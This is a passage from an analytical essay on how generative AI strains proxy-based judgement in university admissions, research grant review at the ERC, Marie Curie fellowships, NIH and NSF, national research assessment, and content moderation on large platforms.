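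These letters show that many professors would rather rely on a supervised proxy, but they are weaker evidence that AI has ruined the essays. Signatories cite a UC San Diego report that found the number of new students with mathematics below high-school level rose about thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, according to Particle.news' *UC STEM Faculty Call for SAT/ACT Math Requirement to Return*. That period includes the pandemic and the end of the test requirement as well as the arrival of ChatGPT. An essay would also reveal little about an applicant's algebra, even if the applicant wrote it without AI.

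Other evidence is mixed. In September 2026, administrators told the university's governing board that more UCLA students were staying enrolled and graduating than before the university dropped the tests (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements*, 2026). In November, researchers told the board that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted more diverse students since then, but that students were less prepared (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026). Both could be true if students catch up after they arrive, or if courses have become easier to pass.

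UC's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, will decide by June 2027 whether to recommend bringing back the SAT and ACT, and is also considering another standardised test, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Academic Senate to consider SBAC as potential SAT, ACT alternative* (2026).

Some private universities moved sooner. Harvard, Brown, Dartmouth, Penn, Stanford and Caltech restored test requirements in 2024 or 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Others, including New York University and the University of Chicago, still let applicants choose whether to send scores.

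A return to tests fits the view that unsupervised work is the main weakness. But as with cover letters, a test score cannot replace everything an essay was meant to show, such as why an applicant wanted to study a subject or what had held them back at school. A college that still wants to know this may have to interview applicants, which takes far more staff time than reading a score.

### What supervision costs

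A written exam needs a room, a fixed time and people to supervise it. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that requiring proctors everywhere would be hardest on institutions with little money. Oral exams cost more because examiners must see students one at a time. For example, four proctors can supervise a three-hour exam for 200 students in 12 hours of staff time, but giving each student a 20-minute oral exam would take about 67 hours. Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026) reports that the information systems professor Chrysanthos Dellarocas expects new forms of assessment to widen the gap between richer and poorer institutions.

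Ansari notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence that supervising students through a webcam detects misconduct, though it might seem cheaper. Rismanchian and colleagues propose setting more problems that are hard to give to a chatbot, such as their graph problems. They admit that this may not work for long, because newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser. Ansari treats such designs as temporary "friction" and recommends that universities rely mainly on supervised or oral checks.

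Supervised tests can also disadvantage some people for reasons unrelated to what they know. Timed exams are hard on students with severe anxiety and on some disabled students, and oral exams can be hard on people speaking a second language. Stanford runs a testing centre for students who need special arrangements, but smaller colleges may struggle to afford one. Plaintiffs in a 2019 lawsuit against UC argued that the SAT and ACT discriminated against disabled students and measured race and wealth more than academic ability, according to KQED's *Should the UCs Reinstate the SAT?* (2026). Signatories of the STEM letter reply that students gain nothing if a university fails to measure gaps in their preparation.

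Supervision also doesn't improve a poor measure, as the Texarkana experiment showed. If colleges give exams more weight because they no longer trust essays, schools and families will have more reason to spend time and money on test preparation, an effect of Campbell's law that doesn't require AI.

Universities want to teach some skills that an exam of a few hours cannot test, such as carrying out a long research project or revising an argument over several weeks. A closed-book exam also doesn't show how well students can use AI, which many of them will need to do at work. Ansari favours keeping the longer assignment and asking students to defend it in a short oral exam. A chatbot might still write much of the assignment, but the student would have to explain and justify it in person. Ansari acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework behind this advice makes assessment more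 accurate in practice.

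## The surge in grant applications since 2022

Some research funders already combine a long piece of unsupervised writing with an oral defence. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, has 91 panels of scientists that each meet twice a year (ERC, 2026). They shortlist applications at the first meeting, then interview and rank the applicants at the second.

Other funders decide from the written application alone. The EU does this for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay researchers to work in another country. *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, from NKS MSC, the programme's German advice office, explains the scoring. Experts score each application out of 100, with 50 points for excellence, 30 for impact and 20 for the work plan. Applications need 70 points to qualify, and the EU funds the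 highest scorers in each of eight fields until the money runs out. In 2025, applications for the main type of fellowship needed a score of 95 to 97 to be funded.

Experts assign these scores using their own judgement, but the criteria steer them towards things that a thorough writer can supply. Reviewers praised measurable goals and detailed communication plans, and criticised applicants who had not explained why gender was irrelevant to their topic. A chatbot can check a draft for such gaps. Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that panels also favour projects that already have data, partners and early results. A language that few people have studied may then remain understudied, because nobody has the data for a competitive proposal.

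The work of writing a proposal used to limit the number of grant applications, because researchers with a small chance of success had good reason not to bother. *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* describes the dozens of hours Munger spent on an ERC proposal that failed. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* reports that another researcher gave an AI model the title and aim of a failed application. After about twenty more prompts, the model had produced a draft that the researcher thought could win funding with some polishing.

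### How much applications have grown

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London published figures from 12 funders in *Nature* in April 2026. Wilsdon also directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with those funders. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about a third in 2025 alone. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for Marie Curie fellowships.

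The Marie Curie figures below come from UKRO's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2024 Call Results Announced*, and from the European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026) and *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

| Call | Applications | Projects funded | Success rate | Unfunded applications with 85 points or more |
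|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,360 | 1,696 | 16.6% | 2,939 |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% | 9,847 |
| 2026 | 21,627 | About 1,600 expected | About 7% | Results due in February 2027 |

### Is AI the cause?

Rees and Wilsdon write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI has affected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Wilsdon still thinks AI probably explains a significant part of the increase, because the sharp rises began soon after ChatGPT's release. Funders cannot easily check this, since they don't know how many applicants used AI.

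Some of the growth probably began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. *Is academic research becoming too competitive?* (Naddaf, 2025) reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, while the success rate fell from 36% to 19%. These figures imply that UKRI was making about as many awards as before, so funding had not kept up with demand. Financial pressure on universities also gives staff a reason to apply, since a grant may be the only way to keep a laboratory running or even to keep a job.

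Other factors also encouraged applications to the Marie Curie fellowships. The 2024 call was the first after Britain rejoined the EU's research programme. In 2025, cuts to American science and a European campaign to attract researchers made Europe more appealing. The European Commission attributes that year's increase to researchers based outside the EU, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. But applicants based in the United States account for only about a tenth of the increase. Their number rose by 185% to 998, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026), while total applications rose by 6,706.

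The fellowship has two versions. In 2025, applications for European Fellowships rose by 70% and applications for Global Fellowships by 17%, according to Horizonte Europa (2026). People of any nationality can apply for a European Fellowship, but Global Fellowships, which begin with a period outside Europe, are only for citizens and long-term residents of the EU and associated countries. If AI had simply made proposals easier to write, applications for both should have grown at a similar rate. This rough comparison suggests that demand from abroad mattered a great deal, though AI may have helped foreign applicants most, and Europeans may have become less keen to move to the United States.

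In 2026, however, the two grew by about 27% and 21%. A shared cause, such as AI, fits that year better than 2025.

AI is also unlikely to have been the only cause because the trend differed between funders. Naddaf reports that the Research Council of Norway had seen no major change by late 2025, although Norwegian researchers could use the same chatbots as everyone else. The most plausible explanation is that funding shortages and political events gave more people a reason to apply, and AI made applying easier.

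The ERC's latest figures are even harder to interpret. Applications for its Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, rose by 60% to 7,710 in October 2026, and it expects to fund 4.8% of them. Applications had grown by only 13% and 22% in the two previous calls, but Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC had also widened eligibility from people two to seven years past their PhD to anyone up to ten years past it.

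### Have the scores become less reliable?

Marie Curie scores rose along with the number of applications. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that about 5% of proposals fell below the 70-point threshold in 2025, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Counting both the funded projects and the unfunded ones in the table above, the proportion with at least 85 points rose from about 45% in 2024 to 68% in 2025.

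Stafford (2026) calls the paper direct evidence that the signals reviewers use have become less reliable. It is certainly evidence that scores have bunched near the top, but the cause is less clear. According to Munger, scores were very consistent from 2018 to 2024, so they did not jump in the first two rounds after ChatGPT's release. Better models or wider use could explain the delay. But in 2025 the European Commission also introduced a new format for evaluation reports that asks experts to assess every aspect of each criterion, which may have changed how they scored. Munger adds that scores changed much less in social science than in physics. Since every field used the new format, this is some evidence that the format isn't the whole explanation.

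If every score rose equally, the same proposals would win, but small disagreements matter more when scores are close together. If a proposal's score is the average of three experts' marks and one expert takes off three points for a thin communication plan, the score falls by one point. A drop from 97.5 to 96.5 would have been enough to lose a European Fellowship in physics. To show that scores had become less reliable, researchers would need to have separate panels score the same proposals, or compare scores with how the projects turned out.

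Reviewers often disagreed even before AI. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj put agreement between reviewers at about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also say that a quarter of funding decisions would change with different reviewers. As in hiring, there may have been less good judgement for AI to undermine than the claim about proxies implies.

### A panel with 57% more proposals

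To estimate roughly how much volume alone could harm a panel's decisions, suppose it has 100 proposals, money for 16 grants and time for 300 careful readings. Applications then rise by 57%, but the money and time stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 157 |
| Careful readings of each proposal | 3 | 1.9 |
| Success rate | 16% | 10% |
| Correlation between average score and merit | 0.62 | 0.53 |

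The last row is a rough estimate. It treats the 0.17 from Renganathan and colleagues as the correlation, r, between two readers' scores, and assumes that readers agree only because both see some of a proposal's real merit. The correlation between merit and the average of n readings is then

√(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

AI could also reduce r by making proposals harder to tell apart. A fall in r from 0.17 to about 0.12 would reduce accuracy here as much as the 57% increase in proposals.

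But a larger pool also contains more good proposals. If the new applicants are as strong as the old ones and merit follows a bell curve, the average merit of the funded projects hardly changes, going from 0.94 to 0.93 standard deviations above the average applicant. The increase mostly hurts applicants, because many more of them write proposals that fail. The funder's choices become clearly worse if the new applicants are weaker, or if r also falls. With r at 0.12, the average merit of the funded projects drops to about 0.8.

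Real panels have faced larger increases. The ERC designed its system for panels with 50 to 150 proposals, and some now have more than 250. If a panel has 40 hours for discussion in its one-week meeting, it can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but less than ten on each of 250. The ERC has stopped requiring panels to discuss every project in depth, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

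Applicants who can draft a proposal in an afternoon lose little by trying, so low success rates discourage them less than they normally would. Munger argues that once the result looks like a lottery, everyone has a reason to submit as many proposals as possible.

### What funders are using instead

Funders can try to reduce the number of proposals, or they can rely less on the text of each one. Some of these changes give reviewers more time for judgement, while others replace one proxy with another.

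| Response | What it relies on besides the proposal | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on applications | Nothing | Reviewers have more time |
| Limit on resubmission | The applicant's earlier score | Reviewers have more time, but an old score excludes some people |
| Lottery after review | Chance, among similar proposals | Reviewers decide only the clear cases |
| Lottery before review | Chance, among all who enter | Reviewers can read the remaining proposals closely |
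| Track record | Publications and past grants | A new proxy, unless someone reads the work |
| AI shortlisting | A model's prediction | Reviewers may see only what the model selects |

#### Caps and resubmission limits

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would not fund applications substantially developed by AI. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans impossible to enforce. The cap is easy to enforce, but it affects only people who apply unusually often. If 10,000 researchers each submit two applications instead of one, the NIH receives 10,000 more without anyone reaching the limit.

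The ERC is much stricter, normally allowing each researcher only one proposal under its 2027 programme, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*. Starting Grant applications still rose by 60%, because a limit per person does not stop more people from applying.

The ERC also makes some unsuccessful applicants wait before they can reapply. Those who received a C, the lowest grade, at the first stage miss the next two annual calls, and those who received a B miss one. On 16 April 2026, the ERC announced that it would extend these restrictions by a year. More than 1,000 researchers soon signed an open letter against the change, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). They argued that it would discourage bold ideas and hurt early-career researchers. On 29 April, the ERC (2026) dropped the extension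 for all affected schemes except Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of researchers.

Resubmission limits give panels more time, but they use a person's last score as a proxy for the quality of their next proposal. If a quarter of decisions would change with different reviewers, the ERC must be shutting out some people because of bad luck. Waiting can also make a good proposal worse. Munger had planned to study political influencers on video platforms, a subject that changes quickly.

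The open letter suggested asking applicants for a two-page outline first and inviting only some of them to submit a full proposal. Reviewers could read outlines faster, but chatbots can write them even more easily than full proposals. The signatories also asked for more panels, which would preserve judgement if the ERC could find enough reviewers.

#### Lotteries

Several funders now draw lots for some of their grants. *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes three approaches. Since 2022, the Swiss National Science Foundation has estimated a range of possible ranks for each proposal. If the range crosses the funding line, the panel may draw lots. The British Academy draws lots among all applications that pass a quality threshold. A foundation in Hamburg holds its draw before review, to decide who may submit a full application.

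The Swiss method relies on reviewers' judgement where they can clearly tell proposals apart. The British method depends on where the threshold is set. In the 2025 Marie Curie round, 15,836 of the 16,836 evaluated proposals scored at least 70 points, so a draw among them would have been almost the same as a draw among all the proposals. A funder whose scores have bunched together would have to set a much higher threshold, where reviewers may no longer agree.

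The Hamburg method saves reviewers the most time, and it cut the estimated cost of review by about 68%. Women's share of the grants rose from 38% to about 47%. But the draw eliminates some excellent ideas before anyone reads them.

Lotteries may attract even more applications. After the British Academy began using one, applications rose by about 70%, and the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%. People who had expected reviewers to overlook them may have felt they had a fair chance. This is good for access but doesn't reduce the number of proposals.

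The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that luck has always affected which good proposals win. Critics reply that a draw ignores how well a project fits with existing methods and questions, which experts can judge. Nauta's *Lottery proposals* (2026) argues that science will suffer if funders discourage expert judgement. That objection is stronger against drawing lots among all acceptable proposals than against using chance where experts cannot agree.

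#### Track records

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to pay less attention to the written proposal and more to the research team and its previous work. A track record is harder to fake than a plan because a chatbot cannot quickly invent ten years of experiments. Reviewers who read an applicant's best papers would still be using judgement. But Rees and Wilsdon also suggest having AI compare applicants on measures such as publication impact and collaboration, which would introduce new proxies.

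Like the reputation scores on Freelancer.com, these measures favour people who have already succeeded. RoRI acknowledges that using them could concentrate money on those people and disadvantage early-career researchers. The Australian Academy of Science also warns that AI could weaken publication metrics and leave no other proxy for quality.

#### AI-assisted review

Funders can also use AI to save reviewers' time, and the AI's influence depends on the task. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, includes two examples. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers, which leaves the assessment to people. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI to score proposals before review. In 2025, its algorithms marked 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

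La Caixa trained its model on successful applications from earlier years. Such a model can learn past panels' preferences and mistakes, and may underrate unusual ideas. *Fair or Flawed?* (Sikimić, 2025) argues that funders should let reviewers override AI suggestions. This power protects a proposal only if a reviewer still has time to read it.

If applicants also use AI, both routes operate at once. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees warns that the system could end up measuring how well AI agents imitate what funders rewarded in the past. An applicant with a conventional idea might then do better than one with an original idea that a panel would have preferred.

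*AI enters the grant game, picking winners* describes a programme at Imperial College London that has eliminated applications and instead uses an AI tool to find climate-related research close to commercial use. Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh, received an unexpected email offering £35,000 for her work on bacteria that turn disposable cutlery into a solvent. Eliminating applications stops researchers from using chatbots to improve them, but it also leaves researchers no chance to explain ideas the tool has missed. It also gives whoever controls the tool great influence over which research gets money.

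## Does the form of review matter? NIH, NSF and national research assessment

Some funders fund proposals in order of the scores experts give them, as the EU does with its Marie Curie fellowships. Others treat the scores as advice to an official, who makes the choice. If relying on proxies makes institutions brittle, AI should distort funding decisions more where scores determine them than where an official can depart from the scores.

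Two American public funders can be roughly compared. Until the end of 2025, many parts of the NIH tied their grants closely to reviewers' scores. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, gave its staff more discretion.

### How the two agencies chose

NIH reviewers rate applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from the NIH's neurology institute, NINDS, explains that at least three reviewers assess each application before a committee meets to discuss the most promising ones. Committee members then give their own scores. According to NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, the final score is the average of these, rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by 10, so an average of 1.34 becomes 13. Some applications also get a percentile, which shows how they rank against others, and lower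 is better for both the final score and the percentile.

Many institutes then set a payline, a cut-off for funding. NIAID (2022) funded most applications in order of score or percentile. Its initial paylines for 2023 were the 10th percentile for established researchers' main project grants, the 14th for new researchers and a score of 26 for exploratory grants. Suppose 20 people give an exploratory proposal an average rating of 2.8, for a score of 28. If clearer writing persuades four of them to improve their rating by one point, the score becomes 26 and the proposal reaches the payline.

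However, the NIH did not rely on a formula alone. NIH (2025) explains that only about half of its institutes and centres set paylines, and that those that did could reject an application inside the line or fund one outside it.

Outside experts also review proposals at NSF, but a programme officer, a staff member who knows the field, recommends which ones to fund. A more senior official checks the recommendation. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) describes the reviews as "one of several factors" in the officer's decision. Officers also try to support a range of ideas, early-career researchers and institutions that have received little federal money. In 2021, NSF made 11,344 awards. Funded proposals had an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, and NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals that were rated at least that high.

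Experts read the proposals at both agencies. The main difference was how closely the people who then chose which proposals to fund had to follow the experts' average score, so the two agencies differ less than a formula and a human reader would.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI but does not require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), so researchers have to estimate how much applicants use it. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large American universities, about 1,600 of them to NSF and 4,100 to the NIH. They include rejected proposals, which outsiders can rarely see. The paper also covers the published abstracts of 131,000 awards. Both sets span 2021 to 2025.

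For each agency, they took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 condense each one into bullet points and expand the points into a new abstract. Words such as "crucial" became more common, and plain words such as "develop" became rarer. For any one word,

share of sentences containing it = (1 − α) × p + α × q

where p is the share among human sentences, q is the share among the model's sentences, and α is the proportion of sentences that AI has modified. For example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a set of proposals, α is 25%. Qian and colleagues combined many words and chose the α that best fitted each text.

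Estimated AI use in abstracts rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had modified roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

These estimates are themselves a proxy for AI use, and they miss researchers who ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the proposal alone. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) tracked how often 68 words and phrases typical of AI appeared in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UKRI. It has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI but not at the NIH. The fall may mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models use these words less, or that writers have learnt to remove them.

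Another weakness of the published abstracts is that signs of AI in them could come from either the researcher or the NSF programme officer. Under NSF's *Chapter III*, the part of its rulebook that covers review, the abstract of an award is an NSF document, and a programme officer may ask the researcher to help prepare it. The confidential proposals do not have this problem.

### Proposals closer to recently funded work

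Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive each abstract was using a model that turns scientific texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. They calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked it by this distance against other abstracts from its own year. An abstract at the 90th percentile is further from the previous year's funded work than 90% of the others.

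Comparing heavy users of AI with other researchers could be misleading, because the two groups may differ in ability, experience or choice of subject. Qian and colleagues therefore compared proposals by the same person. A researcher's ability and reputation are much the same from one proposal to the next, so they cannot easily explain why the proposals with more signs of AI are closer to recent awards. They also adjusted for the year, the field and the amount of money.

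Qian and colleagues defined low AI involvement as the 25th percentile of their estimates and high involvement as the 75th. Distinctiveness was lower at high involvement than at low involvement, by about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. For an NSF award, that would mean a drop from the 50th percentile of distinctiveness to about the 45th.

The same pattern appeared in the confidential proposals, so it begins before the agency chooses what to fund. NSF officers are supposed to fund a range of ideas, but their discretion did not remove the pattern from the awards. We would expect this if the weakness lies in the unsupervised work that reaches a funder, since reviewers can only choose among the proposals they get.

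Qian and colleagues checked whether AI had changed only the wording by measuring the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. On average, these were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the content of the newer proposals differed too. But the link between AI and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant when they used a model from Google's Gemini family, instead of GPT-3.5, to identify AI writing. They think GPT-3.5 is the better guide because most researchers were using ChatGPT at the time.

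It is also unclear whether AI caused the change. A researcher may write an ambitious proposal by hand and have a chatbot write a routine one, in which case the routine project explains both the AI use and the similarity. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as correlations. Times Higher Education goes further in its headline, claiming that AI reduces originality, but a proposal on a familiar subject can still contain an original idea.

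The results also do not show how much the whole range of funded research has narrowed, because the measure ranks abstracts against others from the same year. If every abstract moved closer to past awards by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same.

### Success at the NIH but not at NSF

| Going from low to high AI involvement | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | Down 4 percentile points | Down 5 percentile points |
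| Chance of funding | Up 4 percentage points | No detectable change |
| Papers from each award | Up 5% | No detectable change |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The second row fits the claim about proxies. If AI helps a proposal match what reviewers expect, its score should improve a little. Where a payline decides funding, that small improvement can lift the proposal past the cutoff. At NSF, a programme officer can still decide that a smoothly written proposal adds little to what the agency already supports.

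However, the difference between the agencies is less certain than the table suggests. The NSF estimate rests on only about 800 proposals with a known result. An increase in AI use that goes with 4 extra points at the NIH could go with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4 at the NSF. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a gap this large would appear about 11% of the time even if AI made the same difference at both agencies.

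The NIH result appears only when the analysis compares proposals by the same person. Across all the NIH proposals, those with more signs of AI were not detectably more successful, perhaps because researchers with weaker prospects used AI more. The analysis also counts a proposal once for each of its investigators, even though it has only one outcome, which may make the estimate look more precise than it is.

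The agencies differ more clearly in the number of papers that their awards produced, but this is weaker evidence of how they chose what to fund. Researchers funded by NSF often produce software, data or instruments, which a count of papers leaves out. NSF staff also help write award abstracts, which could hide a link between researchers' use of AI and their output. Qian and colleagues found that the agencies still differed when they compared only biomedical and clinical projects, so the mix of subjects doesn't fully explain the difference. That check covered publications but not the chance of funding.

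Even if the difference in success is real, paylines may not be the reason. NIH reviewers may put more weight on early data and a feasible plan, which AI may help applicants present well. Qian and colleagues call such institutional explanations "speculative" and did not test them. A better test would compare the NIH institutes that used paylines with those that did not, since they share a scoring system and work in related fields.

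A higher success rate also does not mean that the NIH chose badly. Awards with more signs of AI led to slightly more papers, with no detectable fall in highly cited ones. AI may have helped some researchers explain sound projects more clearly. Unusual projects may still have been lost, but one or two years of publications are unlikely to reveal that.

### Both agencies have since changed their rules

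The NIH stopped relying on paylines in January 2026. Its institutes now consider reviewers' written comments as well as their scores, along with priorities and budgets. Jon Lorsch, an NIH deputy director, said this makes peer review more important (NIH, 2026). If paylines gave AI-assisted proposals their advantage, that advantage should shrink among grants decided after the change.

In August 2026, the NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, even to its own programme staff. Staff would see only whether an application was in the top 25%, the next 25% or below both (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). Small improvements in score would then matter only near the boundaries between groups. But the top group would be more than twice as large as the group within NIAID's 10th-percentile payline, so officials would have to choose among those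 applications on other grounds.

Programme officers at NSF have also gained discretion, though largely because the agency is short of staff and time. After a 43-day government shutdown, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two and, in rare cases, lets an NSF employee write one of them. Officers can also recommend an award without a panel discussion. However, they may have less advice and less time when they make these judgements.

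More discretion brings back the problem Porter described. Without scores or a cut-off, outsiders find it harder to tell whether an official rejected a proposal for good scientific reasons, out of favouritism or under political pressure.

### Counting papers or reading them

Many governments also assess the research that universities have already done, often to decide how much money each university gets. These systems differ from one another more sharply than the NIH and NSF do. Some count publications, while others ask experts to read a selection of them. Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman, in *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, consider how AI could affect each kind.

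They think systems that pay universities for the number of papers they publish are in the most danger. Suppose two universities publish 1,000 papers each and split a fixed budget equally. If one uses AI to publish another 500, its share rises to 60%, whether or not the extra papers are any good. If both publish 500 more, their shares stay the same, but their staff have spent time on papers that may be of no use to anyone.

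A publication count depends partly on judgement, because editors and reviewers normally decide what journals accept. The government relies on their work without paying for it or checking it. That work is getting harder. Rushforth and colleagues cite a 33% rise in submissions between 2025 and 2026 at journals that use ScholarOne, a common submission system. They also report that papers using one American public health database rose from four a year before 2022 to 190 in the first ten months of 2024. If journals accept more weak papers, a system that only counts papers can't detect the change.

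Expert panels, such as those in Britain's Research Excellence Framework and its Italian counterpart, can give a weak paper a low mark. Their judgement should help more here than judgement did with cover letters, which mattered mostly as evidence of effort. Panels assess whether a paper contributes something, and a sound result is useful however little effort it took to write up.

But panels need time to find out whether a result is sound. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when they don't have enough. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by superficial signs, such as impressive-looking technical detail. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

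1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r is the variance of the errors in superficial judgements divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 4 and reviewers check everything, the correlation is 1. If the number of papers doubles and they can check only half, it falls to 0.71, and if they can check only a quarter, it falls to 0.55. The model optimistically assumes that a proper check always reveals a paper's true quality.

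Authors in the model divide their effort between doing sound research and making it look good, and they shift towards appearances as checks become rarer or AI makes appearances easier to improve. You and colleagues show that authors may stop trying to do sound research while a journal's or conference's past decisions still look reliable. The result is theoretical, but it explains how a panel can keep its formal discretion and still end up deciding by proxy.

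Reviewers can also hand their judgement to AI. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, AI wrote 21% of the 76,000 reviews for 2026 without human help, according to Rushforth and colleagues. They expect some reviewers in national assessments to use it secretly, since universities might sue over a decision that a commercial model had influenced. Governments may also decide that panels are not worth their cost, because AI scores agree fairly well with those of experts. The company that supplied the model would then have some influence over which universities get money.

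Rushforth and colleagues see the least danger in the Dutch system, which gives advice instead of competitive ratings. University departments evaluate themselves, then discuss the results with a panel in person. A department could have AI write its self-evaluation, but its members would still have to answer the panel's questions. The department would also gain little by cheating, because the results do not directly affect its funding.

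This ranking puts publication counts at the highest risk and panels at lower risk, which supports the claim about proxies. But Rushforth and colleagues describe plausible outcomes, and most of their evidence comes from journals and conferences, not from national assessments that have failed. The Dutch system also differs from the others in several ways at once, since it combines expert judgement with face-to-face questions and low stakes. A publication count that had no effect on funding might hold up fairly well too, because universities would have little reason to inflate it.

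## Content moderation on large platforms

Social media companies have gone further than research funders in turning decisions into rules. Whether a post does harm depends on who wrote it, who will read it and what they know about each other. The owner of a small forum can consider all of this, as volunteers on sites such as Wikipedia still do. Facebook and Instagram have billions of users, so their owner, Meta, needs a question that thousands of strangers can answer quickly and consistently. Like other large platforms, it asks whether a post breaks a written rule.

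### From harm to a score

These rules have become very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policies of Bluesky, a smaller network, compared with 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. Most of Meta's text is detailed instructions for applying the rules, and a person would need nearly two hours to read it all. A reviewer who has to check 600 posts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, which is enough time to match a post to a rule but not to find out what its writer meant.

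Platforms then use reviewers' decisions to train classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories. Suppose a rule bans a slur, and reviewers label 1,000 posts that contain it. In 900, the writer is attacking someone, and in the other 100, members of the insulted group are using the word affectionately among themselves. If the reviewers follow the rule strictly, they label all 1,000 as violations. Training adjusts the classifier to match these labels as closely as possible, so it learns to treat the slur alone as a violation. It then scores each new post from 0 to 1. The platform might remove posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer.

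The company tests the classifier by comparing its output with reviewers' labels for posts that were not in the training data. In this example, the classifier would be 100% accurate on that test, but it would misjudge whether the writer was attacking anyone in about one post in ten. Random mistakes by tired reviewers do less damage because they partly cancel out. When the rule requires a mistake, reviewers make it consistently, so the classifier learns it, and anyone who checks the classifier by the same rule will miss it.

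### What the reported figures measure

Platforms publish many figures about moderation, but few of them show how often a decision was right.

| Figure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Posts or accounts the platform took down | How many it should have kept |
| Proactive rate | Share of removed posts that the platform found before a user reported them | Harmful posts that nobody found |
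| Turnaround time | Time between a report and a decision | Whether the decision was right |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that really break the rules | Violations the system missed |
| Recall | Share of violations that the system flags | Harmless posts it flags |
| Reversal rate | Share of appealed decisions that the platform or an outside body overturns | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed |

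For example, a platform that correctly removes 100 posts, 97 of which it found before users reported them, has a proactive rate of 97%. If it missed another 1,000 violations, its recall is about 9%.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has made more of this information public. It requires platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when restricting their posts or accounts, and to send a copy to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. According to kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, 154 platforms of all kinds reported over 10 billion decisions in one six-month period. That is about 640 a second, far more than people could make one at a time.

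The DSA Transparency Database contains a platform's stated grounds for a decision but not the post itself, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the decision was right. Platforms also have to state whether they used automation, but the shares of automated decisions are hard to compare because they include both deleting copies of a video that a person has already banned and letting a model judge a new joke. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) cites earlier research that found inconsistencies in this self-reported data and large differences in how much automation platforms reported.

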